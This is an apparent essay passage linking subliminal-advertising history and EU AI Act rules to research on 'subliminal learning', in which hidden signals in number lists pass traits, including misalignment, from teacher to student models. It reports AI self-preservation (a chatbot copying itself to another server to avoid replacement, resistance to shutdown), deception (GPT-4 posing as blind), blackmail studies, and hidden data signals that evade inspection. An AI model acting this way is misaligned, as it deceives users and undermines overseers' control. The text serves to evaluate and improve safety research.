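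Suppose a cinema's AI system flashed "eat popcorn" when each audience was most susceptible, and sales rose by Vicary's 57.5 per cent. The system would meet the condition about subliminal techniques, and perhaps the ones about distorted behaviour and changed decisions. But buying a box of popcorn is not a significant harm, so Article 5(1)(a) would probably not prohibit the system. Using the same flashes to push gambling on people already in debt would be a much clearer breach.

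The European Commission's 2021 proposal covered subliminal techniques but not other kinds of manipulation or deception in general. The broader wording, added later, matters in practice because an investigator can read a chatbot's deceptive messages, whereas there is little scientific evidence that hidden messages persuade anybody.

The Commission published guidelines on the prohibition in February 2025. They aren't binding, but they give a better idea of what the Commission thinks it covers. Their examples include images flashed too quickly to register, sounds too faint to notice, and pictures hidden inside other pictures. The guidelines' approach to distortion draws on European consumer law, which already uses a similar test for unfair selling. They also call for a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm.

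The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, authorities have been able to fine companies up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. By the end of 2025, no authority had announced a fine under the prohibition. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to the Act, chiefly to delay the rules for high-risk systems, but proposed no change to the wording of Article 5(1)(a).

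The prohibition would almost certainly not cover a preference for owls that passes from one model to another through lists of numbers. The Act protects people, and the student model is not a person. Engineers who inspect the numbers miss the hidden signal, but it doesn't distort their behaviour.

The answer could change once the student model starts talking to the public. If it had learned from its teacher to manipulate users, and led them into seriously harmful decisions, the company might breach the Act without knowing about the habit. According to the Act's introduction, a provider need not have intended the harm. The company could still argue that its system wasn't "purposefully" manipulative, an argument nobody has tested in court. Any breach would lie in what the model did to its users, whether the habit came from hidden signals or plain examples. The Act's duties to assess and reduce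 risks from the most powerful general-purpose models fit the training problem better.

### Two reasons for a rule

Most of these rules rest on one of two grounds. Some require that the technique has an effect or is likely to have one, while others treat an attempt to bypass people's awareness as deceptive in itself.

| Rule or case | What it covers | Must the technique work? |
|---|---|---|
| US broadcasters' code, 1958–83 | Television stations that signed up | No, an attempt is enough |
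| FCC notice, 1974 | US radio and television | No |
| US alcohol rules, 1984 | Advertisements for alcoholic drinks | No, an attempt is enough |
| UK Communications Act 2003 | Television and radio | No |
| EU audiovisual directives | Advertising on television, on-demand services and video platforms | No |
| Judas Priest claim for damages, 1990 | One song | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | AI systems | In practice, yes |

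Whether a rule covers attempts or effects determines what evidence officials need. To enforce a rule about attempts, the FCC needs the tape and some indication of who put the message there. These are ordinary facts, and they emerged quickly in the Husker-Du case. A rule about effects requires proof that people behaved differently because of the message, which researchers have mostly failed to find in half a century of experiments. If the AI Act's conditions had applied to American television in 1973, the company behind "Get it" would probably have escaped liability.

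Attempts at subliminal influence can be worth banning even if they have no effect. Viewers agree to watch a programme on the understanding that they can see what is in it, and a broadcaster who hides something breaks that understanding. Hidden signals can also help advertisers get round other rules. Silverglate cites a 1988 trade article about Shelly Palmer, an advertising copywriter and singer who altered the soundtracks of commercials. Palmer could reportedly evade a ban on casino noises in broadcast advertisements by making the noises too faint to notice.

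Silverglate's main objection is that people constantly influence one another in ways they don't notice, through tone of voice, posture and background music. A rule against all influence below awareness would cover most conversation. If officials tried to narrow the rule by effect, they would have to rely on effects nobody can measure, and speakers couldn't know in advance what was legal. This is a strong argument against a broad rule. It has less force against a rule about words flashed for a few hundredths of a second in an advertisement. Advertisers would use other methods instead, and Silverglate himself accepts that the case for restricting advertising is more persuasive.

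### Should officials wait for proof?

In 1957 nobody knew whether Vicary was right. Waiting for better evidence was risky, because if the flashes worked, someone might have used them in an election before the experiments were finished. By a simple test, a rule is worth having if *p* × *H* is greater than *B*, where *p* is the chance that the technique works, *H* is the harm it would do if it did, and *B* is the burden the rule imposes.

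For flashed advertisements, *C* was tiny because no honest business depended on them, and advertising executives such as Walter Weir already doubted that they were worth buying. Even a one per cent chance that hidden messages could swing an election would have justified a narrow ban. According to the law review note, some advertisers also wanted an effective ban before competition forced them all to use the technique.

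The calculation changes when *C* is large. A small chance of a vague harm wouldn't justify the heavy burden of a rule that made film-makers answer for every faint sound. Officials writing early rules also tend to focus on the example that first frightened people. The alcohol bureau wrote about "very brief" images because of the popcorn story, even though the complaint it was considering concerned pictures that stayed visible on the page.

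Another drawback of a ban is that people take it as proof that the banned technique works, because they assume governments wouldn't bother to prohibit something useless. The FCC's notice is no evidence about whether hidden messages work. The FCC said it objected to them whether or not they were effective, so it would have issued the same notice in either case. The notice would be evidence if officials had issued it because they had seen good data, but those in Washington had seen only a television programme.

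Officials can reduce this misunderstanding by stating the reason for a rule in the rule itself. The FCC did so in 1974, when it said that subliminal broadcasts were contrary to the public interest whether effective or not, and it repeated the point in its manual for the public. Headline writers may still shorten this to "banned".

A ban can also make it harder to find out whether a claim is true. Television stations were the obvious place to test this one on a large audience, but the 1958 code discouraged its members from trying. The code treated a station that was secretly selling something the same as one that, like Carpenter's, was alternating days to see whether the message had any effect. The broadcasters could have allowed announced experiments, on condition that the station published the results whatever they were.

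## How AI safety researchers can check, repeat and report such findings

Vicary never released the sales records from his popcorn test, so nobody could check them. For the owl experiment, Cloud and colleagues published their data, code and control experiments, and reported the animals and models for which the effect failed. When van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the work, they found the code well documented and ran it with few changes, which left them time to try new traits and another model.

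Findings about AI can spread the way Vicary's did. In a single autumn, his percentages went from "it is claimed" in one newspaper to plain fact in a magazine, although nobody had learned anything new about the cinema. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) describes a talk that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, gave in London in July 2025. He told the audience about a chatbot that copied itself to another server after researchers said they would replace it. "This has already happened," he said. To judge how worried to be, a listener would need to know how often the model did this and what instructions it had received.

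### Talking apes and scheming models

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Scheming here means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want.

Washoe, a chimpanzee raised by Allen and Beatrix Gardner, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, but nobody had estimated how often two signs would make a sensible pair by chance. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, once hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would interpret for him in the African jungle. When he reviewed his video recordings of Nim's sessions, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs begging for an orange. Terrace published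 his results in 1979, and funding for the field collapsed.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on AI scheming: too many anecdotes, too few controls, vague theories and language that exaggerates the findings. In one famous case, GPT-4 pretended to be blind while trying to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In another study, models gave wrong answers after being told to, which might only show that they follow instructions.

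They also suggest a control for the many experiments in which researchers give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task and to shut down, and report that it sometimes resists shutdown. Researchers could also give the model a harmless pair that conflicts equally, such as telling it to recommend one dessert and that another is better. If the model wavers as often about desserts, the shutdown result probably has more to do with conflicting instructions than with self-preservation.

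A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised papers welcomed the critique and agreed that any claim about how often models misbehave needs controls. But a single example can disprove the claim that a model never breaks its rules, or show that a model is capable of a behaviour too complicated to be an accident. The same researcher objected that a study of AI blackmail had included a prominent statement that its scenario was artificial, and thought the ape research might have been more on the right track than its critics allow.

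The distinction between "can happen" and "often happens" also matters for subliminal learning, but even showing that hidden transmission can happen requires a control. This is because, unlike a blackmail threat, which any reader can recognise, the answer "owl" doesn't show whether a list of numbers caused it.

The sharpest disagreement was about words such as "pretend" and "understand". Summerfield and colleagues think that researchers often use them without evidence that a model has the beliefs they imply. One commenter replied that avoiding these words would make papers harder to read for no scientific gain, and that it is reasonable to say the character a chatbot plays has beliefs. Another pointed out that nobody can define deception without mentioning what the deceiver believes. In the owl experiment, researchers can mostly avoid the argument by reporting how often a student model gives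 each answer. Saying that a student "loves owls" adds nothing testable and may be wrong, since one student also named owls as its least favourite animal.

### A procedure for checking a new result

Researchers should start with the comparison, which needs at least two control students. One should learn from a teacher with no system prompt. Because any system prompt might change the teacher's numbers, another should learn from a teacher prompted to have a different favourite. Everything else, including the number of lists and the training settings, should be the same for every student.

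Cloud and colleagues found that, in Gemma 3 4B, students whose teachers favoured other animals named the target animal 13 per cent less often than the untrained model did. For two animals, even the student whose teacher favoured that animal named it less often than before training, but students of other teachers showed a larger drop. Someone who compared only the results before and after training would have counted both animals as failures.

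Researchers also need to repeat the right part of the experiment. A seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, so changing it shows how much the result depends on luck. Luck affects both the lists the teacher writes and the training of the student. With *L* sets of lists and *R* training runs on each set, the standard error of the average result is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_L^2}{L} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{L R}}$$

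Here σ<sub>L</sub> is the typical variation between sets of lists, and σ<sub>R</sub> is the variation between training runs on the same set. Suppose they are 20 and 5 percentage points. Five runs on one set give a standard error of about 20 points, but researchers who look only at the spread between runs will think it is about 2 points. One run on each of five sets needs the same amount of training and reduces the standard error to about 9 points.

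They should then try several models, including at least one from another family, and tune the training for each. A failure is hard to interpret without a control student trained on text that openly praises owls, comparable to the ordinary advertisements in Indianapolis. If the control student changes and the student trained on numbers doesn't, the hidden signal has failed. If neither changes, the training was probably too weak to teach the model anything about owls. The Zurich team had no such control for Ministral, so it's hard to know whether that model resists hidden signals or barely responded to the training.

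Researchers can also use the openly trained student to judge how much the hidden signal matters. Zühlke and colleagues changed models' behaviour with readable descriptions that made up only 0.4 per cent of the training data. If a few plain sentences have a stronger effect than 10,000 lists of numbers, a company should check its training data for such sentences first.

Anyone who calls a signal hidden should state who looked for it, with what tool, and how well that tool finds clues known to be there. Researchers can measure this by planting some faint references to owls and counting how many the tool catches. Reading a sample is a weaker test than it seems. If a person reads 300 random examples and finds no clue, as many as one in a hundred could still contain one, because

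$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

In a set of 10,000, that would be 100 examples. If one example in 200 contains a clue, as in the Catholicism data, someone who reads 300 examples has about a 22 per cent chance of missing every clue. A weak tool can also miss clues, so removing the examples it flags doesn't ensure that the rest are clean. Similarly, people who score at chance on a short awareness test may still have seen the word.

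Finally, researchers should list every trait they tried, including those that didn't transfer. Suppose a team tests 20 animals, none of which can really pass from teacher to student. By the usual standard, the chance that at least one will appear to transfer is

$$1 - 0.975^{20} \approx 0.40$$

Reporting the failures also helps other people work out what the successes have in common.

### How much should a repeat change anyone's mind?

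Bayes' rule gives a way to update a belief when new evidence arrives:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if the claim is true})}{P(\text{evidence if the claim is false})}$$

Suppose someone thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that a service works, and the man selling it then announces that it does. If he would be just as likely to say so if it didn't work, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 5 per cent, however many newspapers repeat his announcement.

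Another team's repeat of the experiment would succeed 80 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 8 per cent of the time if it were false. A success is therefore ten times as likely if the claim is true, so it raises the odds to 10 to 19, a probability of about 34 per cent. A second, independent success raises the odds to 100 to 19, or about 84 per cent.

But suppose the second team uses the first team's settings, and that those settings may contain a flaw that produces the effect every time. Of the 8 per cent of repeats that would succeed if the claim were false, let 5 points come from this flaw and 3 from bad luck. Once the first repeat has succeeded, the chance that the second will also succeed even though the claim is false is

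$$\frac{0.05 + 0.95 \times (0.03/0.95)^2}{0.08} \approx 0.64$$

The second success is therefore only 0.80/0.64, or about 1.26, times likelier if the claim is true.

| Evidence, starting from 5% | How many times likelier if the claim is true | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement by someone with a motive | 1 | 5% |
| One successful repeat | 10 | 34% |
| Then a second success, independent | 10 | 84% |
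| Or a second success with the same settings | 1.26 | 40% |
| Or an independent failure | 0.22 | 10% |

The starting figure is a guess, and the result depends on it. Two independent successes would raise a starting figure of 1 per cent to about 50 per cent, and one of 20 per cent to about 96 per cent. But if people who disagree write down their starting figures, they can see whether they disagree about the evidence or only about how plausible the claim sounded beforehand.

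The Zurich repeat used the original code and LoRA rank. It makes it much less likely that the original result was due to chance, but it would have repeated any mistake in the shared code. The experiments in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* and the reply by Feng and colleagues varied the training settings, so they give more information about how general the effect is.

It makes sense to start with a direct replication, under the original conditions, and then change one condition at a time. A team that changes the model, the data and the training all at once, and finds nothing, won't know why. Van der Weijden's team acknowledges that its results may differ from the original ones because it used other models. Somebody should also write new code from the published description, because a mistake in the original program is unlikely to appear in the new one too.

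### Plans and opponents

Preregistration is harder to enforce when an experiment takes an afternoon. Psychologists who need 230 thirsty volunteers can't easily run a study in secret and register it afterwards, but someone fine-tuning a small model can. Researchers can address this by registering a rule that leaves some details to chance, such as taking their random seeds from the next public lottery draw.

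Cloud and colleagues used a fixed rule to choose animals for Qwen and Gemma, including every animal that the untrained model chose at least 2 per cent of the time. They did this because earlier runs on GPT-4.1 nano had suggested that a preference passed more reliably if the model already named the animal fairly often. Van der Weijden's team chose actors and politicians from the top, middle and bottom of the models' own answers, while aiming for a spread of regions. This left room for their own judgment, as they admit, and a registered rule would have removed most of it.

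Summerfield and colleagues also recommend adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design an experiment together and agree beforehand what each result would mean. This would have suited the dispute over LoRA. The two sides could have agreed on the ranks, the animals and the number of lists. Most importantly, they would have had to agree on how to choose the learning rate, because a preference may not pass at all at some learning rates. Instead, they argued through separate papers for five months. Collaboration might not have been faster, and opponents can share a blind spot, but neither side could have changed its standard after seeing the results.

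### Where to publish a repeat

Researchers have little reason to repeat other people's work if nobody will publish the results. In 2026, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has a reproducibility track that welcomes successful, partial and failed replications. Researchers publish these papers in a separate journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and can present them at the conference.

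BlackboxNLP, a workshop on how language models work, runs a reproducibility challenge and asks entrants to test results against random and trivial baselines and on new datasets and settings. The BlackboxNLP (2026) call for papers also lists a special track on reproducibility and reliability. The Zurich team's code repository has the workshop's name in its title, so the challenge may have prompted the team to repeat the work.

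The NeurIPS track covers claims from leading conferences and journals since 2025. Much AI safety research first appears in blog posts, and Summerfield and colleagues could find no sign that any of the main papers they cite as evidence of scheming had passed peer review. Read strictly, the rule would have excluded the owl experiment for almost nine months, from its announcement in July 2025 until *Nature* published it. People form opinions during those months, so tracks like this should also accept repeats of experiments from widely discussed preprints.

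### When the model disappears

Vicary's critics could have repeated his test in another cinema, but outside researchers can't recreate GPT-4.1 nano because only OpenAI has its weights. On 22 April 2026, a week after *Nature* published the paper, OpenAI gave notice that it would retire the model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* list gave 23 October as the shutdown date for GPT-4.1 nano and all its fine-tuned versions, which would include the owl students.

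The larger GPT-4.1, used in the misalignment experiments, is also being withdrawn. OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026. Since 2 July, only customers who had used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days have had access to fine-tuning, and they will lose it on 6 January 2027. GPT-4.1 and its fine-tuned versions will shut down on 14 January 2027, after which researchers outside OpenAI will no longer be able to test the student models that recommended murder.

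Researchers can still use the published lists to study the signal, but a student built on another model will probably learn little from them. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, but a small university team probably couldn't afford it.

Researchers can make their results easier to repeat by running the main experiment on at least one open-weight model and saving the trained student models. Companies could help by letting outside teams repeat important experiments before closing access to a model, or by answering basic questions about how the training worked.

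### What to report, and how to correct it

Researchers who report hidden transmission should state at least the model, the trait, the training method, the comparison rate and the known failures. Vicary's announcement would have looked weak if he had had to include the equivalent details.

| | Owl experiment | Vicary's cinema test |
|---|---|---|
| Model or audience | GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student | 45,699 people at an unnamed New Jersey cinema |
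| Trait or behaviour | Naming owls as favourite animal | Buying popcorn and Coca-Cola |
| Method | Fine-tuning on 10,000 filtered number lists, ten times over, through a service whose details are not public | Messages flashed every five seconds for six weeks |
| Result and comparison | Over 60%, against 12% before training, with no comparable rise in the control student | Rises of 57.5% or 57.7% and of 18.1% over "usual" sales, with no counts |
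| Known failures | Most pairs of different models. Much weaker when the numbers are shuffled | None given |

The methods section should include details such as the LoRA rank, learning rate, optimiser, system prompts and the teacher model's temperature, which sets how randomly the teacher chooses each digit. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that a preference for cats passed to the student best when the teacher always wrote its most likely digit, while a preference for eagles passed better when the choices were more random.

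A press officer needs a shorter version, such as "Student models built on GPT-4.1 nano named owls in over 60 per cent of answers, up from 12 per cent, after training on numbers from a copy that favoured owls; the effect rarely transferred to different models." Summerfield and colleagues point out that caveats don't stop other people from citing a preliminary result as firm evidence. A caveat is harder to drop when it is in the same sentence as the result than when it is in an appendix.

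Claims also change after publication. In July 2025 Cloud and colleagues wrote that the effect occurred only when teacher and student shared a base model. The *Nature* version also allows for "behaviourally matched" models, and Feng and colleagues later found slight transfer from Qwen to Llama. Someone who read only the first announcement would not know that the original condition had been loosened.

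Researchers could keep a dated note at the top of each announcement, stating the current claim, what changed and which replication prompted the change. The note should list failed replications as prominently as successful ones. The same applies to critics. The title *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* needed such a note by November 2026, when Feng and colleagues passed a preference for owls between models using full fine-tuning instead of LoRA.

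### Acting before the evidence is complete

That example shows how too much scepticism can do harm. A company that used full fine-tuning might have read the June paper, decided it was safe and run no checks for the five months before the reply appeared.

Scepticism about scheming can go out of date too. Most of the evidence that Summerfield and colleagues criticised in 2025 came from staged experiments. In 2026 Common Dreams reported that a study by the Center for Long-Term Resilience, backed by the same UK institute, had found a sharp rise over six months in chatbots lying to users and scheming against them. Part of the rise may be due to more people using chatbots or reporting problems, but critics can't dismiss reports from ordinary use as products of contrived experiments.

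Summerfield and colleagues accept that AI changes quickly, and that adding every possible control could delay a paper until it no longer matters, but they think researchers now favour speed too much. The owl experiment suggests that speed and rigour conflict less when a team releases its code with the first announcement. By the end of 2025, at least two other groups had published work on how the effect happens, months before *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version.

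They also consider the argument that scheming would be so dangerous that researchers should accept any kind of evidence for it. They reject this, because letting the stakes affect how one judges evidence encourages groupthink, and false alarms damage the whole field's credibility. They are right that a danger doesn't become more likely just because it would be terrible. But a company can take precautions against something it thinks is unlikely, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire. The test for early rules works for precautions too, once it includes *e*, the share of the harm that the precaution would prevent:

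$$p \times e \times H > B$$

If a claim has a 5 per cent chance of being true, a precaution that would prevent half the harm is justified only if the harm would be more than 40 times the burden of the precaution. At an 84 per cent chance, the harm need be only about 2.4 times the burden. Precautions that impose little burden can therefore make sense before anyone has repeated the experiment, but more burdensome ones should usually wait until someone has.

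Keeping records is among the easiest measures. Cloud and colleagues recommend tracking where models and training data come from. A company can record which model wrote each batch of data, what instructions it had and which base model it came from. If a problem appears later, the company can find the affected student models. These records would also help if somebody had deliberately planted a trait in the data, or if the problem came from a few plain examples that the filter had missed.

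A company can also avoid using a model that has failed its safety tests to write training data for models with the same starting point, even if the data look harmless. Cloud and colleagues note that a model is likely to be misaligned at some point before its safety training ends, so using early versions as teachers is risky. Avoiding them has little downside if a better-behaved teacher is available. Switching to a teacher from another model family should reduce the risk further, but it may lower the quality of the data, and it offers less protection when the data are ordinary text.

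Testing the student before and after training also takes fairly little work. The company should test with the system prompt customers will see and also without one, because a preference can disappear when the prompt changes. For a small sample of projects, it could train a control student on data from a different teacher. Examining a model's internal activity may catch things that don't show up in its answers, but that takes more skill, and most existing methods require some idea of what to look for.

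Banning distillation or throwing away all data written by related models would be premature, because companies depend on both and nobody has shown that a deployed product acquired a harmful trait this way. Some safeguards that seem sensible could backfire, as the conflicting results on penalties suggest. Before penalising a student model for departing from its starting point, a company should train students with and without the penalty and check which ones pick up the trait.
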